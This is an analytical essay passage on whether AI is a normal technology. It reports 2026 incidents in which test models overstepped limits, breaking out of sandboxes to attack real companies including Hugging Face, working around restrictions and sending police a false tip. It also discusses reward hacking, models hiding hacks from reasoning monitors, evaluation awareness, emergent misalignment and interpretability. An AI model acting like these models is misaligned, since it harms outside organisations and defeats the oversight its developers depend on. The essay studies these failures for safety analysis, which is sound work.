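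The harm varied across the four cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with its fictional target, took several hundred rows of data and deleted some records. It recognised that the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model compromised one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that it tried to exit eight times before it attacked an outside machine. The model also viewed one person's private information. This case did not meet Van de Poel's condition that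 somebody be able to stop the experiment, even though the model itself was trying to stop.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had believed what it told them. By September it regretted inferring what the models believed from what they wrote. It had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that real harm was possible, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also reran the research model that had stopped, and in most reruns the model kept attacking, so the reassuring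 first result was probably luck.

The same contractor, Irregular, was involved in other incidents. Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an unnamed outside service after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. Meta blamed the misconfiguration and promised a full account, while Irregular said that nothing had broken out of a sandbox. Hamit (2026) describes in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* another OpenAI case involving Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target.

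Milder cases have also occurred outside cybersecurity exercises. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a false tip about seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not mention forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the tip more than two months later, a delay the police called unacceptable.

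Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another case, in which an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. A further case arose while a company researcher was using a model at work, which is neither a test nor public deployment. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

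### How ordinary the error was

Much of this supports the normal-technology view. One contractor's mistake led to all four of Anthropic's break-ins, Meta's, and one of OpenAI's, so these six are closer to a single accident than to independent ones. Anthropic believes its four would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. It later found that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

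In the language of Asilomar, both companies had relied on physical containment alone. They had deliberately removed the safeguards that accompany a model wherever it runs, which are the nearest thing AI has to biological containment. When OpenAI recreated the conditions afterwards, it found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both companies have adopted versions of familiar remedies such as better isolation, keeping monitors switched on, and clear rules about who may halt a run.

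Even so, the claim that risks are realised at deployment is false as it stands. Hugging Face had to deal with a real intrusion by a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The affected organisations had not agreed to be part of anyone's research, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not even noticed that they were affected. Counting any internet connection as deployment would rescue the claim, but it would also mean that OpenAI's training runs became deployments in May without its leaders realising, and the advice to worry less about development and more about deployment would lose its point.

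The Hugging Face incident is also harder to describe as an ordinary leak. OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated", and the company had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the models got out by finding weaknesses that its engineers did not know about. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that the models had been misusing, without understanding the extent of the problem. By 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready, the models were back on the internet. Water leaking from a pipe does not search for another weak joint after a repair. The incident is also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to rely on limits outside the system, because the sandbox was such a limit and the models got past it without improving themselves.

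Researchers cannot isolate a model when the test requires access to the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case from August in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The testers could have withheld access, but they would have learned less about how the model behaves online. Anthropic has asked the field to discuss how to weigh the realism of such tests against their danger. Asilomar's weakened bacteria posed less of a dilemma, because researchers could study the same gene in a strain that could not survive outside the laboratory.

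Keeping research apart from use has probably become harder for the systems of 2026, but not impossible. As with experiments on smallpox, the separation in AI experiments now lasts only as long as the containment does. Research and use could not be kept apart at all for a system that could escape any container in which people could still learn something useful about it. OpenAI's research model was not such a system, because existing monitors would have caught it, but nobody has shown that a much more capable model could not be one.

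The decision to start a training run often exposes outsiders to risk, long before anyone decides whether to release a product. Van de Poel's conditions on containment, monitoring and stopping should therefore apply from that point. OpenAI's response to the incident fits this approach better than it fits the advice to concentrate on deployment. The company paused a type of training on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence that such models would behave acceptably.

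## Training in place of design: what the builders know about the result

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's engineers could repair the sandbox that had failed to contain them. They could not remove the part of the models responsible for the escape, because nobody could identify such a part. A kettle's designer, by contrast, knows what each part does. The second working assumption is that builders know how their device works. Whether it also holds for AI depends on how developers make a model.

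### One update

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's parameters, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. These start as random numbers, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

Training needs data, a loss function and a rule for changing the parameters. In the first and longest stage, the data are a large part of the text on the internet, along with books and computer code. The loss function scores how badly the model predicted that text. It is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model was nearly certain of the right word, the loss is close to zero, and if it thought the right word almost impossible, the loss is large. The update rule is:

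new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter increases. The rule moves the parameter in whichever direction would make the predictions better.

Suppose a toy model has a single parameter, *w*, and predicts whether "boiling" or "empty" follows "the kettle is". It gives "boiling" the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). If *w* starts at 0, *p* is 0.5. The training text says "boiling", so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The gradient is *p* − 1, or −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the new parameter is 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05. The probability of "boiling" rises to 0.512, the loss falls to 0.668, and the program moves on to the next piece of text.

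Training a real model uses the same procedure to adjust all its parameters at once, over trillions of words, so no person chooses their values. Unlike *w* in the toy model, whose purpose is obvious, a single parameter in a large model may play a part in predictions about kettles, tax law and French verbs, and its value makes sense only in combination with the others.

After this stage the model can continue any text, but it is not much use as an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on narrower data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of good answers, and the update rule is the same. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

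### The missing blueprint

Training a model keeps much of the ordinary design sequence. Developers begin with a need and write down requirements, sometimes at great length. They choose the size of the model, the data and the step size, often after trying smaller versions, then test the result and go back if they dislike it. The missing step is between the requirements and the test. The kettle's engineer turns each requirement into physical parts and can say afterwards which part meets which requirement. Nobody does this for a model. Instead, the update rule finds parameter values that score well and leaves no record of why they do.

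Anyone who has the file of parameters and the program that runs it can make an exact copy of the model, so in one sense the developers have a better blueprint than any kettle maker. But the file is like a list of the position of every atom in a kettle. A good enough factory could build the kettle from that list, though an engineer would still have to work out what the bent metal disc was for.

The difference between design and training matters when something goes wrong. If a kettle boils dry with its lid open, an engineer can widen the channel that carries steam to the shut-off switch. A developer whose model gives dangerous medical advice will typically train it further on examples of better advice, then test it to find out what else has changed.

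Developers can even be mistaken about which stage of training gave a model its good behaviour, whereas a kettle manufacturer normally knows which workshop installed the cut-out switch without having to research it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from the first stage of training combined with supervised fine-tuning, and not from stages such as reinforcement learning. The company's interpretability researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn that the finding may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

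### A coin at the end of the level

The loss function or the grader's scores define exactly what the training rewards, but they don't make up for the missing blueprint, because very different goals can earn the same reward.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI released in 2018, in which a character runs and jumps from the left of each level towards a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, a program that chooses the character's moves, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. After the agent became good at the game, they moved the coin. The agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

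During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves and earned the same reward, so nothing in the updates favoured the coin. More training on the same kind of level could not have fixed this, but placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels did help. That change is easy to make, but the researchers had to realise that the coin's position needed to vary.

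For an assistant that answers questions about everything, nobody can list all the goals that would have received the same scores as being honest and helpful. One obvious alternative is to give whatever answers the graders will like. The two goals lead to the same answers when the graders can recognise the truth, but not when the model knows something they don't. A mind more capable than its builders would often know such things, and the more it surpassed its graders, the harder it would be to tell from their scores whether it was honest or ingratiating.

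Written requirements can have gaps too, as the kettle's did when they left out open lids. An engineer can find such a gap by rereading them, but nobody has a written version of what a model has learned to pursue. A mismatch between what the model learned to pursue and what its builders intended does no harm in a video game, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that it could matter once systems can plan and act strategically.

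### From bad code to bank robbery

The ambiguity in CoinRun is easy to see in hindsight, but few people would have guessed what Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through safety training, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, all answered with code that had security weaknesses. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect the group called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the experiment and reproduce its result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

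Wang and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tried the same thing with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and asked each copy 44 questions from the original study. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power.

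Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When a user who needed money quickly asked a copy fine-tuned on bad car advice for ten ideas, its first three were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data.

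To test whether the malice had come from the text of the wrong answers, which another model had written, Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a different model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment again spread well beyond the subject of the training, even though a score carries far less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that the general disposition was already represented inside the model, so training only had to bring it out.

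*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, with 168 questions from outside those fields. Each model answered every question eight times, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. Fine-tuning changed the odds of a bad answer, but most answers were still acceptable.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to teach a model a narrow lesson without making it misaligned more broadly. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the loss on the training data fell, so the models that had learned the lesson better behaved worse elsewhere. They tried five schedules for varying the step size while training a model on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and was meaningfully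 safer on other subjects. They could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its internal state before fine-tuning, but this accounted for only 20 to 50 percent of the variation.

It is less clear how often realistic data would do this. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers people had posted online to chemistry questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted caused more. One possible explanation is that further training of any kind can undo part of the earlier safety training.

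Developers can at least undo the damage with little further training once they notice it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The discovery of this misalignment is more troubling as evidence about what builders know. OpenAI had built GPT-4o and sold access to it, but people outside the company discovered that training it on insecure code would make it recommend crimes.

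### A penalty in the wrong place

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the grader's tests and prints the expected results.

When Google released its model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training (account accompanying Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). To estimate the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that was not part of any product. During the run, terms connected with hacking became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions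 that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty was probably why they stopped in the penalized run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty also caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway as the model learned what its graders would accept.

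The explanation is probably much the same as in CoinRun. A model can reduce this kind of penalty by hacking less or by writing less about hacking, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. One small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. But here developers accidentally obscured the written reasoning, which is their most convenient view of how a model reaches its answers.

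### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, build a much larger argument on facts of this kind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe AI as "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers understand the process that produces a model but not the model itself. They compare the model's parameters to DNA. Someone could have a baby's entire genome, and know how cells copy it, without being able to tell from it what the child will think or want.

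Yudkowsky and Soares infer that developers have no way to install a chosen goal. Developers can only reward behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. A system with new abilities, in new circumstances, would act on whichever of those goals it had acquired. They expect the goals of a superintelligence made this way to differ from human ones, and everyone to die as a result.

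The evidence supports the early steps of this argument better than the last. CoinRun shows that training can leave a goal open, and emergent misalignment shows that a small change in training can alter behaviour in areas far from the subject of that training. Neither shows that the result will usually be bad. If bad advice about cars can make a model malicious in general, then good examples in a few fields might make it decent in general, and the quick recovery after 200 harmless examples gives this some support. When the original finding appeared in February 2025, Yudkowsky himself wrote on X that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good traits had become tangled up with one another inside the model.

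How far developers can rely on such tangling depends on why it occurs. If a model has learned a broad notion of good conduct from human writing, that notion may carry over to situations the developers never thought of. But the model would still be learning from examples and scores, so it could have learned a different notion that fits them equally well without the developers noticing.

### Things that people used before they understood them

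A natural objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people have always relied on things they did not understand. Selective breeding and medicine are much closer to the case of AI than the usual example, the steam engine, whose early builders knew what pushed the piston.

People had turned wolves into dogs and a wild grass into maize thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Like training, breeding consists of keeping whatever does well by some measure and repeating the process, and a narrow measure can have broad effects. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia that bred silver foxes for friendliness towards people. Later generations wagged their tails, and some had floppy ears or patches of white fur, which nobody had selected for. (Critics have since pointed out that the foxes came from fur-farm stock in which some of these traits already existed.)

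Breeders could live with such surprises because the animals changed slowly, the surprises were mostly visible, and people could pen or kill an animal that turned out badly. Not understanding the animals became a much larger problem when people could no longer pen or kill them. In 1957, for example, swarms of African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil. They interbred with local bees, and their aggressive descendants spread north, reaching Texas in 1990.

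Medicine has a more formal substitute for understanding. A doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing how it works if enough patients have taken it under observation and the next patient resembles them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. This approach can fail when new patients differ from those observed. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It seemed unusually safe, but nobody had properly tested its effects in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe damage, typically to their limbs. Someone who understood how the drug acts on an embryo could have foreseen the danger.

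These cases show that people can safely use what nobody understands. As with anaesthetics, the users relied on long experience and the ability to stop. Experience is harder to apply to a system that reacts to being observed. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's report, the blogger thezvi notes that Argon's awareness of evaluations is much higher than before.

### What researchers can read

Interpretability is the attempt to work out a model's operational principle after training. Researchers have an advantage over brain scientists because they can record every number in the model's calculation, change any of them and run it again, but they have difficulty working out what the numbers mean.

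Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second trained network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a set of, in this case, 2.1 million. They compared the model before and after the fine-tuning that misaligned it and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened these features to see how the model's answers changed, and narrowed the list to ten.

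They named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Its activity on a set of test questions distinguished all the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones, and sometimes signaled misalignment before it showed in the models' answers.

This gives researchers some of the knowledge that a kettle's designer has. Zhang and colleagues caution that talk of personas may be more a high-level description than an account of the mechanism. Artificially strengthening the feature shows that it influences behaviour, but not how the rest of the model uses it.

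Other researchers have followed a calculation from one feature to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

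Claude's answer about carrying the one and Anthropic's break-ins are both reasons not to take a model's own account at face value. Still, according to Google's report on Argon, reading the model's written reasoning is one of the company's most effective forms of monitoring. To keep this method effective, Google avoids training directly against its monitors. In Thezvi's summary, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has a motive to, but then does worse on hard tasks.

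If that is right, monitoring works best on tasks hard enough that the model needs to write down its thoughts, and a more capable model would find fewer tasks that hard. The trend is not simple, though. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it did not exist yet.

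As of late 2026, researchers can find features that drive a particular behaviour, trace some calculations, and often catch a model reasoning towards something it should not do. They cannot produce a complete list of a large model's goals. They also cannot show that a dangerous tendency is absent, which is what a builder would most like to know before switching on a very capable system.

### The narrowing window

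Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, think even this much understanding may not last. In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, they warned that time is running out to keep AI intelligible. Without sustained effort, they wrote, people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*).

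According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, one trend behind the warning is that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems. Today's developers at least know how they trained a model, but they might not if another model had chosen the data, the loss function and the grader.

Horvitz and West also say that AI systems are learning more about people, including the fears and the need for belonging behind their preferences, while people understand less and less about the systems. This reverses the normal relation between an engineer and a device. A system that could model its overseers in detail would be well placed to produce whatever reassured them, even if no one intended it to.

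The warning is plausible, but it compares two speeds that nobody has measured. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar concern as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand and control it, and they concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They add that a widening gap does not by itself mean that control is already inadequate. AI also helps people understand AI. Wang and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's model o3 to help interpret the features they had found.

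Full transparency is probably out of reach, and Pettersen, who writes about the editorial from the standpoint of practical philosophy, proposes a lower standard. People should be able to find out what a system optimises, what information it uses, how uncertain it is and who is responsible for any harm. That seems sensible for a program that ranks job applicants, but it is not enough for an agent that can act on its own for days, because knowing what its training optimised is not enough to predict what it will pursue, as CoinRun showed.

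The second working assumption already fails for trained models, whether or not they are more capable than their builders. A small network that reads handwritten postcodes is opaque in much the same way as Gemini, but it worries nobody because it can only output digits. By the standard adopted here, this failure makes AI different in kind from the kettle, but aspirin and Belyaev's foxes differ from the kettle in the same way. Greater capability makes the failure more dangerous, because graders who know less than the model leave more of its goal undetermined and their mistakes guide a system that can do more. Builders who cannot read the goal from the parameters have to rely on predicting what the system will do.

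## How far builders can foresee what a more capable mind will do

The third working assumption is only that builders can name a device's main hazards in advance. People may still use the device, or react to it, in ways nobody expected, and engineers have long experience with that. They have much less experience with devices that search for their own ways to reach a goal and may find one the builders never thought of.

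### A gas that was safe in the kitchen

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why deliberate actions have consequences that nobody anticipated. People may lack the relevant knowledge, or they may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider later effects, or hold values that require the action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change what people do, so that what was predicted doesn't happen.

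At least four of these played a part in the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide and other dangerous gases, which caused a series of fatal accidents. Chemists at Frigidaire, led by Thomas Midgley, looked for a replacement among compounds of carbon with fluorine and chlorine, and developed Freon. Jacobsen explains in *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion* that chemists already knew such compounds evaporate easily and hardly react with anything. CNN (2024) recounts that in 1930 Midgley inhaled some Freon in public and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

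Freon worked as designed. After the Second World War, manufacturers also put CFCs in spray cans, a use Midgley had not intended. Spray cans release their gas instead of keeping it in a closed circuit as refrigerators do. According to Invention & Technology, aerosols released far more CFCs than refrigeration and air conditioning did. By the early 1970s the world was making nearly a million tons of CFCs a year.

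Because the gas reacted with nothing near the ground, it stayed in the air. The chemist Sherwood Rowland heard at a conference in 1972 that practically all of one CFC ever made was still there, and wondered what would become of it. Rowland and a colleague, Mario Molina, calculated that the molecules would drift up to the stratosphere over several decades. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine atoms, which attack ozone, the gas that shields life on land from ultraviolet light:

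Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody in 1930 knew about this reaction, which was ignorance in Merton's sense. The error was to assume that a gas too stable to hurt anyone in a kitchen would be harmless everywhere, when its stability was what allowed it to reach the stratosphere. Immediate interest came in after Rowland and Molina published their calculation in 1974, when industry critics argued that the evidence was too flimsy to act against such useful chemicals. (From then on the loss of ozone was still unintended but no longer unanticipated. The phrase "unintended consequences" tends to blur the two.)

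In 1985 British scientists reported that September ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. Rowland and Molina had predicted greater losses if production continued, and their prediction helped to stop it. WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the weakest since 1992. Full recovery there is expected around 2066, about 136 years after Midgley's demonstration.

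The failure to foresee that CFCs would damage the ozone layer was very large but ordinary, because more knowledge, earlier, would have been enough to prevent it. A CFC molecule behaves the same way in the stratosphere whatever people hope to use it for, so two chemists could work out the damage eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

AI also produces surprises of this sort, such as the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to have encouraged. Taddeo and Floridi (2018), philosophers at Oxford, conceded that no foresight method can map all of AI's unintended consequences, but argued that such methods can still identify likely risks and preferable alternatives. The working assumption requires little more than that. To the extent that surprises come from society, AI makes the assumption harder to satisfy, but it still holds.

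### Wiener and Samuel

It is harder to foresee what programs that search will produce. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims described how to breed simulated creatures, keeping whichever ones moved fastest. Unless he took precautions, the search favoured tall creatures that picked up speed by falling over, which met the measure but wasn't what he intended.

Taddeo and Floridi trace the ethical debate on AI as a new form of agency to a 1960 exchange in the journal *Science* about whether a machine can really surprise its makers. The exchange began with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

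Wiener's evidence came from IBM's work on checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time, reviews the record of past games, and calculates which weights would have corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a machine could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. People who played against these machines found them original in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

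Wiener thought people could perhaps explain any part of such a machine's behaviour sooner or later, but the machine might have finished by then, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". An off switch does not solve this. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be able to halt it at any moment and still go bankrupt, having learned six months too late that the bottles are unsaleable.

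Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. He had already made this point in a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, which the paper turned down. According to Pessimists Archive, he warned in it that machines would do what people asked, not what people ought to have asked.

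Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel said that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

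Samuel knew that his checkers program could surprise him. It learned from its wins and losses, including games against itself, and began beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. Samuel told Burck (1964), for the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, that this did not matter because the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

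Samuel's view is very close to Wiener's. Wiener thought people could understand the machine's moves but not in time, and Samuel thought they could work the moves out given some years. On either account, nobody playing against the machine knows what it will do next. Much of their remaining disagreement was about blame. If the bottle factory ruins its owner, Samuel would blame whoever wrote the instructions, which may be right but doesn't help anyone foresee the ruin.

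### What learning systems did to the argument

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, from 1952, he still complained of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Wiener had been calm about machines in that paper because he then thought them far inferior to the brain in complexity. Samuel (1981) acknowledged that this inferiority had become much less marked, but declared Wiener's calm conclusion valid all the same. With that premise weakened, it's hard to see what still supported the conclusion.

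Burck's article records one apparent exception that Samuel was willing to discuss. Some researchers had built machines whose connections automatically grew stronger after successful responses, as connections in the brain presumably do. In theory these techniques might lead to something that acted independently of people. Samuel thought this highly unlikely, because nobody knew enough about the brain's wiring to imitate it, and put the chance at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. (Burck also passes on an estimate that the parts would cost more than a quintillion dollars. The cell counts, connections and prices in the same article come to about ten billion.)

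Today's models descend from those machines. They are not copies of the brain, and developers built them without first understanding how thinking works, a step Samuel had thought unavoidable. His further claim that people's control over a mechanical brain would increase only as much as their understanding did now reads more like a warning than a reassurance.

The case of AlphaGo supports both sides about equally. In March 2016 this program, trained by Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators but turned out to be excellent. AlphaGo had estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. Its programmers had not put that move in, and could not have. Samuel could answer that they *had* put in the aim of winning, and that the move served their aim by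 a procedure they had specified. This answer works for AlphaGo but not for the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level, because its programmers had not intended that behavior and nobody had written a rule that derived it from anything they did intend.

Wiener's argument has lasted better, though parts of it look dated. OpenAI's models took days to break into Hugging Face, so speed was not the main problem. The company could have stopped them at any point, but it was not running the software that would have alerted it. Wiener's machines also take every wish literally, like the genies of folklore, whereas present models usually grasp what a person means. Wiener assumed, as Samuel did, that somebody puts a purpose into the machine. But training can leave open which goal a model acquires, so builders may now know exactly what they want and still fail to get it.

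### Predicting the result without the moves

Vernor Vinge faced this problem as a writer before engineers did. When he proposed a story about a human being with superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can say that a character is brilliant, but to show the character's ideas, the author has to come up with them.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to chess in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its move in any position, they could have played those moves themselves and beaten Kasparov without the computer. Since they could not play that well, they could not have predicted all its moves.

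The argument is sound, provided that "predict" means predicting without running the program or a copy of it, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. Many chess moves, such as recapturing a queen, are easy to guess, so a weak player may predict most of a strong player's game and fail only at the moments that decide it. The argument shows that there must be some such moments, and that greater effort cannot remove them unless it also makes the programmers better at chess, but it doesn't show how many there are.

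Deep Blue's programmers could still predict something more important than its moves, which was that they would tend to win. Chess players have a formula for this, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which each player has a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

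expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For equal players *d* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A gap of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a gap of 400 raises it to 0.91. At 800 points it is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 99 points from 100 games. As the gap widens, the result becomes easier to predict from the two ratings, even though the weaker player finds the stronger player's moves harder to foresee.

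This kind of forecast might let the builders of a more capable mind predict where its plans will end up without knowing the plans, but only if they know its aim. The formula assumes that both players are trying to win. Suppose the stronger player has secretly decided to lose. Losing on purpose is easy, so its expected score is about 0. An observer who thinks the two aims equally likely should expect a score of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.495. The 800-point advantage, which made the forecast nearly certain when both players were trying to win, is now almost no help in predicting who will win. It only makes the stronger player more likely to achieve its aim, whatever that is.

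Chess also makes this kind of prediction look more useful than it is, because only the result of a game matters. Nobody minds which pieces Deep Blue sacrifices, but outside a game people care a great deal about the means. Someone who predicted in early July that OpenAI's models would find ways to score well on ExploitGym would have been right, but would have learned nothing useful about the danger to Hugging Face. To foresee harm from the result alone, builders would need to know everything the system is trying to bring about and everything it would be unwilling to damage on the way.

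### What unpredictability leaves open

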